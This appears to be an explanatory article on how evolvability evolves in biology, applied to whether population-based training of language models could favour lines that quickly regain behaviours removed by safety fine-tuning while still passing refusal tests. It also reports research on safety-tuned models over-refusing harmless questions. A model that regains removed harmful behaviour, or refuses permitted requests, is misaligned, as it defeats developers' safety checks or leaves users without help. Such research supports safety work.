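# Selection for evolvability under shifting objectives, and whether population-based training favours AI models that quickly regain removed behaviours

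## What do evolvability, population-based training and relearning mean?

Evolvability is the capacity to produce adaptive heritable variation, meaning changes that pass to descendants and help them. A genotype, a lineage or an AI model whose copies continue training can have this capacity. Biologists have long known that some lineages change faster and further than others. Since the 1990s, many of them have also studied how evolvability itself evolves, as Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues recount in *Evolvability* (2025). Its evolution is difficult to explain because natural selection acts on how organisms fare now, while the benefits of evolvability come later.

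Machine learning has a similar procedure called population-based training, in which several models train at once and copies of the strong ones replace the weak ones. Developers also use extra training to stop models from doing things they should not do, but a little more training can sometimes bring such behaviour back. This raises the safety question of whether a changing training target could lead selection to favour models that regain a removed behaviour unusually quickly.

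### Genotype, phenotype and the map between them

An organism's genotype is its inherited material. Its phenotype is the set of traits that it actually has, such as its shape, its chemistry and its behaviour. Fitness measures how well an organism with those traits does at leaving descendants. Selection acts on phenotypes but parents pass on genotypes, so a great deal depends on the rules that connect the two. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, treated these rules as a mathematical function, the genotype-phenotype map. The function assigns to each genotype G the phenotype P that it produces on average over differences in the environment:

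P = f(G)

If some genotypes respond to the environment differently from others, f takes the environment as a second input.

The map determines what a mutation does. Suppose that two genotypes, G₁ and G₂, give the same phenotype, so that f(G₁) = f(G₂), and the two organisms look alike and are equally fit. Suppose we then produce many mutants of each, every one with a single random change. Nearly all the mutants of G₁ might die, while most mutants of G₂ survive and a few do better than their parent. G₂ is then more evolvable than G₁, but inspecting the original organisms would not have shown this.

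Wagner and Altenberg distinguished variation, the differences present in a population now, from variability, the propensity to produce differences. They compared variability to solubility, which describes how a substance would behave in enough solvent, not the state it is in now. A trait that varies must be variable, but a variable trait may show no variation at a given moment. Variation is much easier to measure, because a biologist can take a sample and compute a variance. Measuring variability requires something like the mutational variance, the average amount of new genetic variance that mutations add per generation, which takes elaborate experiments to estimate.

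A species can stay much the same for a long time whether its evolvability is high or low. The horseshoe crab's form, for example, has changed little since the Jurassic. Selection may have kept it the same, or the animal may produce few variants for selection to act on. Pélabon and colleagues list the case as unresolved.

Definitions of evolvability differ on whether the variation must be useful. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart's definition, quoted in *Rethinking Causation in Cancer with Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, is "an organism's capacity to generate heritable phenotypic variation", with no requirement that the variation be useful. Andreas Wagner (2022), in *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection*, requires variation that is both heritable and adaptive. The stricter definition suits a question about selection, since useless variation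 gives a lineage no advantage. A change is adaptive if it raises fitness under whatever conditions hold, and for an AI model those conditions are a score that somebody chose. An adaptive change can therefore still be one that the developers want to avoid.

### First-order and second-order selection

First-order, or direct, selection acts on a change's immediate effect on fitness. Second-order, or indirect, selection acts on a change through the later changes it makes more likely or more useful. First-order selection does not separate G₁ from G₂, because they have the same fitness. Second-order selection can, if both lines last long enough for their descendants to mutate and for those mutations to affect which line does better.

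A modifier is a heritable change that alters the rate or the effects of later changes. A standard example is a mutation that damages DNA repair, which raises the mutation rate and need not affect fitness in any other way.

Two biologists named Wagner have written about evolvability, and they are easy to confuse. Günter P. Wagner co-wrote the 1996 paper and studies variability and the theory of modifiers. In Draghi and Wagner (2008), he and Jeremy Draghi answer the objection that evolvability could evolve only through competition between whole populations, and cite a model he published in 1981. Andreas Wagner, at the University of Zurich, studies robustness (the tendency of a phenotype to stay the same when mutations occur) and direct selection. He thinks second-order selection operates only under restrictive conditions. He proposes that evolvability can evolve more easily through mutations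 that also raise fitness, because direct selection for fitness then increases evolvability too.

A more basic worry about second-order selection is that it seems to require foresight. Draghi and Wagner reply that selection integrates information about the past, and that what matters is "how well past environments predict future ones". The kind of change a population faces is therefore important. A shifting objective is a selection or training target that changes over time. It is recurring if old targets return and novel if they do not. When the objective is recurring, the past is a fair guide to the future, and a lineage may gain from being able to return quickly to an earlier solution, but this ability has no obvious use when the objective is novel.

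### Fine-tuning and removed behaviours

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a broad collection of writing. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning is further training of the same model on narrower data, to fit it for a task or a manner of answering. Safety fine-tuning is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. Developers train it on examples of suitable responses to such requests, or on human feedback about its answers.

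A model can learn to refuse harmful requests from a few hundred safety examples. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) took models that had only been through pretraining and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers, mixed with 256 safety examples. One of them was Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. After training on safety answers that opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, it complied with 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. It also became over-cautious, properly answering only 39% of a set of harmless questions with alarming wording, like "How do I blow up a balloon?" Kim and Kim attribute this to the stock refusals, which led the model to react to surface cues in the request.

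A removed behaviour is one that a model no longer shows after fine-tuning, whether or not the mechanism behind it is gone. The definition leaves this open because outward behaviour does not reveal whether the mechanism remains. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing a behaviour from erasing the internal representations that support it, and says that safety fine-tuning that suppresses a behaviour does not necessarily erase those representations.

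Luo and colleagues also measured relearning time, the number of training steps a model needs to show a removed behaviour again at a set rate, in small models that had learned an artificial grammar. They deleted half of the grammar's rules from the training data and fine-tuned the models until the models stopped producing those rules. Then they restored the full grammar and counted the steps until the deleted rules first made up 0.45 of the rules in a model's output. Under the full grammar, that share should be 0.5. For comparison, they trained an identical network on the same data from a random starting point.

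Relearning time depends on the threshold, the retraining data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Two models' relearning times are comparable only if the experimenter holds all of these fixed.

Relearning time is a disposition, like solubility and variability. Two models may refuse exactly the same requests today, but one may need ten times as much retraining as the other before it stops refusing. The models are analogous to G₁ and G₂. Finding the difference requires retraining a copy of each.

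### Population-based training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that trains several models in parallel, each with its own training settings, such as the learning rate. Every so often, the method scores the models and replaces the weights and settings of those that lag behind with copies from better ones. It then alters the copied settings slightly, and training continues.

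Population-based training uses terms from biology. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) uses populations of eight language models and defines fitness as the evaluation score of a model in its current state. Selection means replacing a model with a fitter one, and mutation means changing the training settings. The fitness scores came from puzzles, other reasoning problems and tasks that involve using software. They don't measure how fast a model would relearn something.

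The biological terms fit imperfectly. A population member passes on its weights and settings, which correspond to the genotype, while its behaviour corresponds to the phenotype. But "mutation" here refers only to changes in the settings. Training changes the weights in a definite direction, and a copy inherits everything its parent has learned so far, whereas animals do not pass on their learning through their genes. A model's evolvability therefore mainly concerns how further training will change it, and random changes play only a small part.

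In population-based training, a modifier could be an inherited learning rate, which alters the effect of every later training step. It could also be something less visible, such as an arrangement of the weights that makes some old behaviour easy to restore. Either could spread by lineage selection, in which whole lines of descent survive or are replaced according to how well their descendants perform. A line of descent here is a chain of copies.

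### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In a hypothetical example, a model takes 2,000 training steps to learn a behaviour from scratch. Safety fine-tuning removes the behaviour, and 100 steps of retraining bring it back. Another line of models has been through many rounds of selection under shifting objectives. If the same behaviour is removed from this line in the same way, and retraining conditions are the same, would it also need 100 steps to regain the behaviour, or only 50?

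The drop from 2,000 steps to 100 illustrates the claim that models relearn removed behaviours fast, which is about single models rather than populations. Psychologists call this effect in people "savings", and *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the nineteenth-century memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus. In that paper, speech-recognition models relearned a lost first language 14% faster than models without that early exposure learned it. In the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, relearning beat learning from scratch at three of the grammar's four levels, provided the fine-tuning had not gone on too long.

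A separate claim is that selection makes models faster learners in general. Frans and Witkowski (2021) make a similar claim in *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*. They argue that large evolving populations, in conditions that keep changing, naturally come to favour individuals whose descendants improve quickly, and they liken this to learning how to learn. The general ability to learn new tasks is called plasticity. If selection had doubled plasticity in the invented example, the selected line would regain its old behaviour in about 50 steps, but it would also learn an unrelated behaviour of the same difficulty in about 1,000 steps, where an unselected model needs 2,000.

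The narrower question here is whether selection makes models faster at regaining a particular removed behaviour. If it does, the selected line would need 50 steps to regain the old behaviour but still about 2,000 to learn an unrelated new one. This version of the question bears most directly on safety, because such a line could pass the same refusal tests as any other model and learn ordinary tasks at an ordinary pace, yet need half as many steps to regain the behaviour that its developers had tried to remove.

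Evidence for one of these claims does not carry over to the others. If every model in a population relearns in exactly 100 steps, relearning is fast, but selection cannot favour it. For that, models must differ in relearning time, copies must inherit the differences, and the differences must at some point affect the score. High plasticity also does not guarantee that a model quickly regains removed behaviours, since a model that learns new material easily might also overwrite old material more thoroughly.

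A real experiment could well show a mixture of both effects. For example, the selected line might regain the removed behaviour in 50 steps instead of 100, and learn an unrelated one in 1,600 steps instead of 2,000. If better general learning shortens both times by the same proportion, it accounts for the fall from 100 steps to 80. Only the remaining fall, from 80 to 50, could be due to selection for regaining that behaviour in particular.

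## Why are some systems' random changes more useful than others'?

Biologists can hardly make a comparison like that of G₁ and G₂ in real animals, since they cannot replace an animal's genetic system with another that builds the same animal. Programmers who try to evolve computer programs by mutation and selection can do the equivalent, because they choose both how to encode a program and what a mutation does to the code.

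### The representation problem

In 1959 Friedberg reported one of the earliest attempts to evolve working programs, and it failed. According to Wagner and Altenberg, his mutations in effect randomised what a program did, so selection had nothing to build on. Pavlicev and Günter Wagner (2012), in *Coming to Grips with Evolvability*, make the same point about conventional programming languages, where almost any random edit is "lethal".

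Koza had much more success in 1992, evolving programs that performed well on tasks as hard as predicting protein structure. He treated each program as a parse tree, a diagram of nested operations, and produced new programs by exchanging whole branches. For example, replacing the branch a + b in (a + b) × c with a − d from another program gives (a − d) × c, which a computer can still evaluate. Changing one character at random could produce an invalid expression such as (a + b( × c.

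Both men used mutation or recombination followed by selection, but they differed in how they represented the programs and in what their genetic operations did to them. Wagner and Altenberg describe the representation problem as how to code a task so that random variation and selection can lead to a solution. A good code makes improvements common enough for selection to find some, even if it doesn't steer mutations towards them. This usually means that small changes in the code have small effects and that better solutions lie close to good ones. Wagner and Altenberg compare this to monkeys trying to produce a verse of Shakespeare. The monkeys have a poor chance with typewriters, but a far better one than with pencil and paper, because a typewriter at least produces letters.

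### Pleiotropy and modularity

Organisms have a similar problem because one gene often affects many traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. A mutation that improves one trait may therefore damage others that already worked well.

Pavlicev and Wagner illustrate the difficulty with a geometric model that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Take an organism with two traits and represent every combination of them as a point on a plane. The organism is at distance d from the best combination, and a mutation moves it a distance m in a random direction. If θ is the angle between that direction and the direction of the best point, the squared distance after the mutation is

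d² + m² − 2dm cos θ

The mutation is an improvement if this is less than d², which requires cos θ > m/2d. The share of directions that satisfy the condition is arccos(m/2d)/π, which is close to a half for very small mutations and falls to a third when m equals d. The share also falls as the number of traits increases. When m equals d, it is a quarter with three traits and about 6% with ten.

Fisher concluded that complex organisms must evolve by very small steps. But later geneticists pointed out that selection barely acts on mutations with very small effects on fitness, so small steps cannot fully explain how complex organisms evolve. Another possible explanation is that most mutations affect only some traits.

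Suppose an animal has two genes, A and B, and two traits, leg length and jaw depth. Its legs are two units too short and its jaw is exactly right. It loses one point of fitness for every unit of error in the legs and two for every unit of error in the jaw, so its fitness starts at −2. A mutation moves one gene up or down by one step.

In one version of the animal, gene A affects only the legs and gene B affects only the jaw, by one unit per step. In the other, each gene affects both traits. Raising A by one step makes the legs one unit longer and the jaw one unit deeper, while raising B by one step makes the legs one unit longer and the jaw one unit shallower.

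| Mutation | Fitness if each gene affects one trait | Fitness if each gene affects both traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | −2 |
| A up | −1 | −3 |
| A down | −3 | −5 |
| B up | −4 | −3 |
| B down | −4 | −5 |

With separate genes, one of the four mutations is an improvement, and repeating it gives a perfect animal, but with shared genes, each mutation is harmful on its own. Raising both A and B by one step would still give a perfect animal, because together they lengthen the legs by two units and their effects on the jaw cancel out. However, selection works against each of these mutations when it occurs alone. If each arises in one birth in 100,000, both arise together in about one birth in 10 billion.

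The separate genes are an example of modularity. Wagner and Altenberg call a genotype-phenotype map modular if each gene mainly affects traits that serve the same function. They describe an experiment in which Halder and colleagues switched on a single fruit-fly gene, *eyeless*, in the wrong parts of the body. Extra eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae, complete with cornea, pigment and cells that responded electrically to light. Changing where the gene was active changed where eyes grew without disturbing how the parts of each eye fitted together.

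Modularity helps only if the modules match the changes that would be useful. If the animal in the example had needed legs one unit longer and a jaw one unit deeper, one mutation in the shared gene A would have provided both changes, while the separate genes would have needed two mutations. Soybean breeders, by contrast, struggle to raise protein and oil content together because the genetic correlation between the two is negative. Pélabon and colleagues, who give the soybean example, add that pleiotropy has a compensating benefit, because each trait has more sources of genetic variation when many genes affect many traits.

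### Facilitated variation

The two-gene example treats development as a pair of sums. The cell biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart looked at how a mutation comes to change a trait as an animal grows. Their 1998 paper *Evolvability* named four properties that make workable variation more likely: versatile proteins, weak regulatory linkage, exploratory processes and compartments. Kirschner still stood by the list when Sridhar asked him about it in *Revisiting Kirschner & Gerhart 1998* (2025).

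Gerhart and Kirschner developed the argument more fully in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation* (2007). They start from the fact that animals share most of their working parts. About 79% of mouse genes have counterparts outside the chordates, the group that includes all vertebrates, and 23% have counterparts even in bacteria and similar single-celled organisms. These genes encode core processes, such as copying DNA, moving cells and passing signals between them. The processes have changed very little since the Cambrian, more than 500 million years ago. New traits come mostly from regulatory changes, which alter when, where and how strongly an animal uses these old processes.

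Gerhart and Kirschner argue that a new trait does not need many regulatory changes at once, because of how the core processes work.

Weak regulatory linkage means that a simple signal can set off a complicated response without containing instructions for it. The responding cells can already produce the whole response but suppress it until the signal arrives. Evolution can therefore replace the signal without rebuilding the response. For example, temperature or crowding determines sex in some fish and reptiles, while chromosomes determine it in other vertebrates, yet the machinery of sexual development is similar in both cases.

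Exploratory processes generate many possibilities, often at random, and keep the few that meet some local condition. For example, ants looking for food wander out from the nest leaving short-lived scent trails, and a trail lasts only if ants that have found food reinforce it on the way back.

Compartments are regions of the embryo in which different control genes are active. An insect embryo has about 100 and a vertebrate embryo perhaps 200. Because of them, the same process can have different results in different places. For example, bone-forming cells produce ribs in the chest but not in the neck. A mutation can therefore change one region without changing the rest.

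Gerhart and Kirschner's main example is the evolution of a forelimb into the wing of a bird or bat. A wing needs bones of new lengths and thicknesses, with muscles, nerves and blood vessels to match. If every tissue needed its own mutations, the change would look hopeless, for the same reason that the two shared genes got stuck. But a limb develops in stages:

1. The early limb bud contains only the cells that will form bone and the inner layer of skin. A mutation that affects the growth of bone takes effect here.
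2. Muscle-forming cells migrate in from the trunk. They settle according to signals from the developing bone and skin, wherever these happen to be.
3. Nerve fibres grow out from the nerve cord in large numbers. Those that happen to reach a muscle receive a protein that stabilises them, and the others shrink back.
4. Cells that are short of oxygen release signals that make nearby blood vessels grow towards them.

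If a mutation lengthens the bones, the other tissues adjust without mutations of their own. Kirschner cites tumours as evidence that this adjustment is general. Blood vessels grow into tumours, although no animal has evolved a blood supply for them, because tumour cells run short of oxygen just as normal cells can.

An experiment on beaks tested the idea more directly. Darwin thought the beaks of the Galapagos finches must have diverged by many tiny steps, since a large change in the upper beak alone would leave it unable to close on the lower one. Clifford Tabin's group found that large-beaked finches produce a signalling protein called Bmp earlier and in larger amounts than small-beaked ones. When the group added Bmp to the developing beaks of chicken embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted each other and the head. This is good evidence that development coordinates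 the parts of a beak by itself, but it doesn't show how often random mutations change Bmp by a useful amount.

That gap helps to explain why many evolutionary biologists have had little use for the theory. Kirschner told Sridhar that population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of gene variants change, typically found it "beside the point" rather than wrong. Pélabon and colleagues make a related criticism of developmental research in general, which they think has given only limited insight into how development produces heritable variation within a population. Facilitated variation also has limits. Galis (2023), in *Evolvability of body plans*, stresses that strong constraints prevent evolution from changing the early formation of organs. Nearly all mammals, for example, have seven neck vertebrae, however long their necks. Galis attributes this to pleiotropy, meaning that changes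 in how these vertebrae form have harmful effects elsewhere in the body.

The largest open question is whether animals have these features because the features made them evolvable. Gerhart and Kirschner think evolvability was a by-product, and that selection favoured robust and adaptable processes because they kept individual animals working when conditions varied. For example, a process that can fit blood vessels to a pregnancy can also fit them to a new kind of limb. In *Beyond Darwin*, Kirschner (2013) was more open to the idea that selection favoured evolvability itself. He suggested that lineages able to vary quickly may have done best after mass extinctions and in empty habitats, and remarked that traditional evolutionary biologists were more afraid of this idea than of his others.

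Pélabon and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated direct selection on evolvability. Modularity can arise in models with little or no selection, and experiments that tried to change it by artificial selection have been inconclusive. Michael Lynch argues that chance may dominate the evolution of genetic architecture in many-celled organisms, because their populations are often too small for weak selection to have much effect. However, *Facilitated Variation*, a simulation paper, reports that features such as modularity can evolve when environments change. The finch and limb examples would look the same whether evolvability was a by-product or a target of selection, so they cannot show which it was.

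### Mutational robustness

Robustness to mutations makes a system more evolvable when a new trait takes several mutations, but it can make the system less evolvable when the trait takes only one.

Suppose two proteins can each mutate at 100 sites, with one possible mutation per site. Of the 100 possible single mutants of each protein, 5 still work for the fragile protein and 50 for the robust one. Each working mutant can then mutate at any of the other 99 sites, so the fragile protein has 5 × 99 = 495 two-step routes through a working intermediate, while the robust protein has 50 × 99 = 4,950. If some double mutants have a useful new function, the robust protein's descendants are more likely to reach one.

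Robustness also lets a protein tolerate the damage that useful mutations do. Mutations that give an enzyme a new activity often make it less stable. Andreas Wagner describes an experiment in which researchers compared a more stable variant of a cytochrome P450 enzyme with a less stable one. After random mutations, the more stable variant was more likely to catalyse reactions with several new substances.

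His best historical example is the steroid hormone receptors, a family of proteins that bind to DNA and control gene activity. Their common ancestor existed more than 450 million years ago and recognised the DNA sequence AGGTCA. After its gene duplicated, one branch of the family came to prefer AGAACA, which differs in two letters. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* attributes this change to three mutations in the part of the protein that touches these letters.

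Another 11 mutations occurred during the same period, outside the part that recognises DNA. They made the receptor's DNA binding more robust to changes in the recognising part, without affecting which sequence it bound. Starr and colleagues reconstructed the ancestral protein and found that these mutations caused a more than 20-fold increase in the proportion of mutant receptors able to bind the new sequence, and shortened the evolutionary paths to a receptor specific to it. This is strong evidence that robustness made this particular change easier, but it does not show that selection favoured the 11 mutations for that reason. Selection can favour robustness itself enough to spread it only where mutations are plentiful, as in some viruses and microbes.

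The kind of robustness a system has also affects its evolvability. In the model systems in *Degeneracy*, identical spare copies of proteins provided plenty of robustness but gave access to few new phenotypes. Replacing the copies with proteins whose functions only partly overlapped made the systems both robust and highly evolvable, even though the total amount of each function stayed the same.

Hidden variation is also not always useful once it appears. Pélabon and colleagues cite an experiment in *E. coli* bacteria in which a fluorescent protein evolved towards a new target faster in populations that had stored up hidden mutations. But they also cite work on fruit flies whose population had fallen sharply. These flies showed more heritable variation in their resistance to drying out, but their resistance did not increase any faster when the researchers selected for it.

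## How can selection favour a capacity that pays off only later?

Features that make useful mutations more common, such as modularity and robustness, bring no benefit until those mutations occur. In the meantime, a lineage with these features could die out by chance or lose to a rival with a more immediate advantage. But Günter Wagner showed in 1981 that when selection spreads a useful mutation, it can also spread the feature that gave rise to it, as long as both stay in the same genome.

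### Wagner's equation

Suppose that a population reproduces asexually, so that each offspring inherits the whole genome of a single parent. Every individual carries one of two versions of a modifier, and the versions differ in how quickly their carriers improve through mutation and selection. Let p be the share of the population with version 1 and q the share with version 2. Let m₁ and m₂ be the mean fitnesses of the two groups, expressed as growth rates per generation. Draghi and Wagner, in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model*, give the 1981 result as

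dp/dt = pq(m₁ − m₂)

The left-hand side is the rate at which version 1 spreads, and no term on the right depends on the future. At any moment, the group with the higher average fitness increases its share of the population. But if version 1 makes useful mutations more common, its carriers accumulate more of them and m₁ gradually rises above m₂. Version 1 then spreads along with the mutations it helped to produce.

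For example, suppose that version 1 starts in 1% of the population, that the two groups are equally fit at first, and that version 1's lead grows by 0.0005 per generation. After t generations, m₁ − m₂ is 0.0005t. Dividing the equation by pq shows that ln(p/q) changes at the rate m₁ − m₂. It starts at ln(1/99), which is about −4.6, so

ln(p/q) = −4.6 + 0.00025t²

Version 1 makes up half of the population after about 136 generations, when this equals zero. A mutation with a direct advantage of 0.034 from the start would take about as long.

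Now suppose that version 1 also has a direct cost of 0.02. The difference in fitness becomes −0.02 + 0.0005t, and

ln(p/q) = −4.6 − 0.02t + 0.00025t²

Version 1 now needs about 181 generations to reach half of the population.

| Generation | Share of version 1 with no cost | Share of version 1 with a cost of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0.67% |
| 100 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 150 | 74% | 12% |
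| 200 | 99.6% | 80% |

With the fitness penalty, version 1 becomes rarer for 40 generations and doesn't return to its starting share until generation 80. In a population of 100 million, about 670,000 carriers would remain at the lowest point. In a population of 300, about two would remain, and chance could easily eliminate both. Population size therefore matters a great deal for any feature that lowers fitness before raising it.

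The more changeable group's lead also grows only while there are improvements left to make. *Selection, generalized transmission and the evolution of modifier genes* (Altenberg and Feldman, 1987) placed several earlier results in a general theory of the reduction principle. In a population at equilibrium, selection favours modifiers that reduce mutation, recombination and migration, if the modifiers have no direct effect on fitness. The population is already well adapted, so new combinations and mutations mostly do harm. Wagner's equation still holds, but the more changeable group now falls behind.

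### Mutators and robustness

The simplest modifiers are mutators, which damage DNA repair. Suppose a mutator with 100 times the normal mutation rate makes up 0.1% of a bacterial population that has just entered a new environment. It will produce about 9% of the new beneficial mutations, so the next successful one has roughly a 9% chance of occurring in a genome that carries the mutator. If it does, and the mutation takes over the population, the mutator takes over with it, a process biologists call hitchhiking.

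Mutators often become common in this way when *E. coli* bacteria, which seldom recombine their genes, enter new environments. *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (2020) describes 12 strictly asexual *E. coli* populations that have adapted to the same laboratory conditions for more than 73,000 generations. Some have evolved defects in DNA repair that vastly increase their mutation rates. Biologists still debate whether such cases mean that selection adjusts mutation rates to a useful level. A hitchhiking mutator spreads because of one beneficial mutation, and its other effects may be harmful. Andreas Wagner points out that a mutator's advantage is usually short-lived, because most of the mutations it causes are harmful once the population is well adapted.

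Robustness, by contrast, spreads because a robust genotype has more neutral mutations and fewer harmful ones, so it loses fewer descendants. This advantage is small because it depends on rare mutations. If one offspring in 100,000 has a mutation in a certain gene, making all of those mutations harmless saves at most one offspring in 100,000.

In a population of N individuals, chance swamps differences in fitness much smaller than 1/N. Robustness can reduce harmful mutations only by turning them into neutral ones, so its advantage cannot exceed the robust type's neutral mutation rate μ. For selection to notice it, μ must be greater than 1/N, or

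Nμ > 1

With a neutral mutation rate of one in 100,000, a population of 10 million easily meets this condition, while a population of 10,000 does not. Andreas Wagner thinks mutations are too rare for many organisms with more complex cells, such as animals and plants, to meet it.

Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007), in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, tested the effect of population size by evolving cytochrome P450 proteins in the laboratory. The populations differed in size but had the same mutation rate and the same selection pressure, which only required the proteins to keep working. Proteins from the larger population tended to become more robust to mutations and more stable. Since only population size differed, this is good evidence that indirect selection can favour robustness.

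### Competition among many mutations

Wagner's equation describes what happens once a lead is growing, but a new modifier starts in a single individual, whose descendants may all die out before any useful mutation occurs. In *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, Ferrare and Good (2024) calculated how likely such a modifier is to take over the population and compared this with the chance for a neutral mutation, which is 1/N, where N is the population size.

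How selection can favour such a capacity depends on how many beneficial mutations are present at once. In a small population, one beneficial mutation arises and takes over before the next appears. Whether a modifier succeeds then usually depends on a single mutation, and a modest improvement in the modifier's prospects raises its chance of success only roughly in proportion.

In a large population, many lineages with different beneficial mutations compete at the same time, which biologists call clonal interference. Because its rivals keep acquiring beneficial mutations, a lineage must usually acquire several more of its own before it takes over the population. If it has an advantage at each step, the advantages multiply.

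Ferrare and Good first treat all beneficial mutations as equally useful. Let s be the fitness benefit of each one, U the rate at which they occur, and x the lead of the fittest individuals over the population average. R is how many times likelier the modifier is to take over than a neutral mutation. For a modifier that moderately increases the benefit of later mutations from s to s′,

ln R ≈ [1 − (s/s′)²] × ln √(Ns × NU)

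For a modifier that changes their rate from U to U′,

ln R ≈ (x/s) × ln(U′/U)

In many of their simulations, N was 100 million, s was 0.01 and U was one in 100,000. With these values, the logarithm of the square root is about 10.4 and x/s is about 4, so a modifier that makes later mutations 20% more beneficial is roughly 20 times as likely to take over as a neutral mutation. One that makes them 20% more frequent is only about twice as likely.

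The size of a mutation's benefit matters more than the mutation rate because its effect on a lineage's growth accumulates. A lineage with a 20% higher mutation rate produces 20% more mutants at each step. A lineage whose mutations are more beneficial grows faster after each one, so it has more individuals in which the next mutation can occur, and its growth-rate advantage over its rivals increases with every mutation.

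Ferrare and Good extended the theory to mutations that differ in how beneficial they are, as real ones do. The mutations that matter most are at least as beneficial as those that typically take over the population. Selection can strongly favour a modifier that makes a few of these available, even if the modifier hardly changes the average effect of a mutation. But a lineage could lose access to most weakly beneficial mutations with almost no effect on its prospects. Measuring the average effect of mutations, or their overall rate, can therefore miss the differences that selection acts on.

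The same competition helps a modifier spread despite a direct cost. Ferrare and Good found that, in large populations, a modifier can be favoured even if its cost exceeds the benefit of a typical successful mutation. If mutations took over one at a time, such a cost would usually stop the modifier from spreading.

However, large populations can also select for evolutionary dead ends, which are genotypes with no beneficial mutations left. Selection favours a dead end if its immediate benefit is at least about 0.4 times the fittest individuals' lead over the population average. For example, if that lead is equivalent to four typical mutations, the dead end needs a benefit equivalent to only about 1.6. It can then take over before its rivals overtake it, and adaptation stops.

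Indirect selection therefore depends on the next few mutations and is largely unaffected by what a lineage might achieve after the competition ends, so a modifier's effect need not last long. In simulations, a modifier whose effect disappeared after two or three further mutations did nearly as well as one whose effect was permanent.

The theory applies to asexual populations in a constant environment. It doesn't cover modifiers whose benefits appear only after conditions change.

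### Replaying evolution in *E. coli*

Ferrare and Good's main empirical example comes from one population in the long-term *E. coli* experiment. Woods, Barrick and colleagues, in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), revived bacteria frozen after 500 generations. They knew from later samples which mutations would take over the population. They picked two strains that already had some of these mutations (the eventual winners) and two from lineages that would die out (the eventual losers).

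In direct competition, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers, a gap that Ferrare and Good convert to about 4.4% on their logarithmic scale. Had the gap stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct in about another 350 generations.

To test whether the winners had just been lucky, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four strains and let all 40 evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the two types had coexisted in the original experiment. They then took a random bacterium from each population and competed winners' descendants against losers' descendants. On average, the winners' descendants were now fitter by 2.1%, or about 1.4% on Ferrare and Good's scale. Not every one beat every rival, but the result was too consistent to attribute to a single lucky mutation.

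The winners needed several mutations to get ahead. Their first successful mutations were better than the losers' by 1.8 percentage points, which would still have left them about 4.5% behind. In Ferrare and Good's theory, this is how a large population should favour evolvability.

The winners and losers also mutated at similar rates. Woods and colleagues sequenced four of the winners' descendants and four of the losers', and found 16 new mutations in the first group and 15 in the second. Part of the difference between winners and losers involved *spoT*, a gene that controls the activity of many other genes. Six of the winners' 20 descendants had mutations in it, compared with none of the losers' 20. When Woods and colleagues inserted one such mutation into the original strains, it greatly helped a winner but had no significant effect on a loser.

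The reason seems to be an earlier mutation in the losers, in a gene that affects how DNA coils. It gave them faster gains early on but made the later *spoT* mutation nearly useless. The winners had a different mutation in the coiling gene, so they could still benefit from the *spoT* mutation without having acquired any special ability to evolve.

*Idiosyncratic evolvability among single-point ribosomal mutants towards multi-aminoglycoside resistance* (Sánchez-Maroto, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a general tendency across microbes for less fit genotypes to adapt more. This could be a simpler explanation for why the winners caught up, since a strain that is further behind often has more to gain. But it doesn't obviously explain why they overtook the others, and the *spoT* result identifies a specific difference between the strains.

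It is less clear how often such differences decide the outcome in nature. Akst, in *Evolvability, observed* (2011), quotes the population geneticist Michael Desai, who was not involved in the study, as saying that the question is "how common are these sort of interactions". Ferrare and Good suspect, plausibly, that the known cases are only a fraction of the total because the relevant differences are hard to detect, but nobody has counted the cases.

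### Four objections

Natural selection can favour traits for their long-term effects without foreseeing the future because, as Draghi and Wagner argue, it integrates information about the past. This applies to ordinary traits as well as evolvability. Suppose that plants of type A leave three offspring each in wet years and 0.2 in dry ones, while plants of type B leave 1.2 every year. Over one wet year and one dry year, type A multiplies by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and type B by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If the years keep alternating, selection favours B, even though A does much better in wet years. Evolvability can likewise spread when the changes that used to be useful remain useful. In the *E. coli* experiment, conditions never changed, so there was no new environment to predict. The common objection that selection cannot foresee the future still has some force, because a genotype can outcompete the others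 even if its descendants will later reach a dead end.

Draghi and Wagner argue that selection for evolvability doesn't need group selection, meaning competition between whole populations. They attribute the opposing view to Michael Lynch, among others, and think the 1981 equation refutes it. Group selection might seem necessary because evolution changes populations, not individuals. In the equation, however, both versions of the modifier belong to the same population, and one spreads because the individuals that carry it leave more descendants. An experimenter can also make whole lineages compete, as Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) did with bacteria in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, but the equation doesn't require this. Draghi and Wagner seem clearly right that such selection is possible, though how strong it is in a given species is a separate question.

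Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy raised a more serious problem in 2006. In sexual species, recombination separates a modifier from the mutations it helped produce. If a rare mutator and a beneficial mutation are on different chromosomes, an offspring that inherits the mutation has only about an even chance of also inheriting the mutator. After ten generations, fewer than one in 1,000 carriers of the mutation would still have the mutator from the same ancestor. The mutation could then spread through the whole population without making the mutator common.

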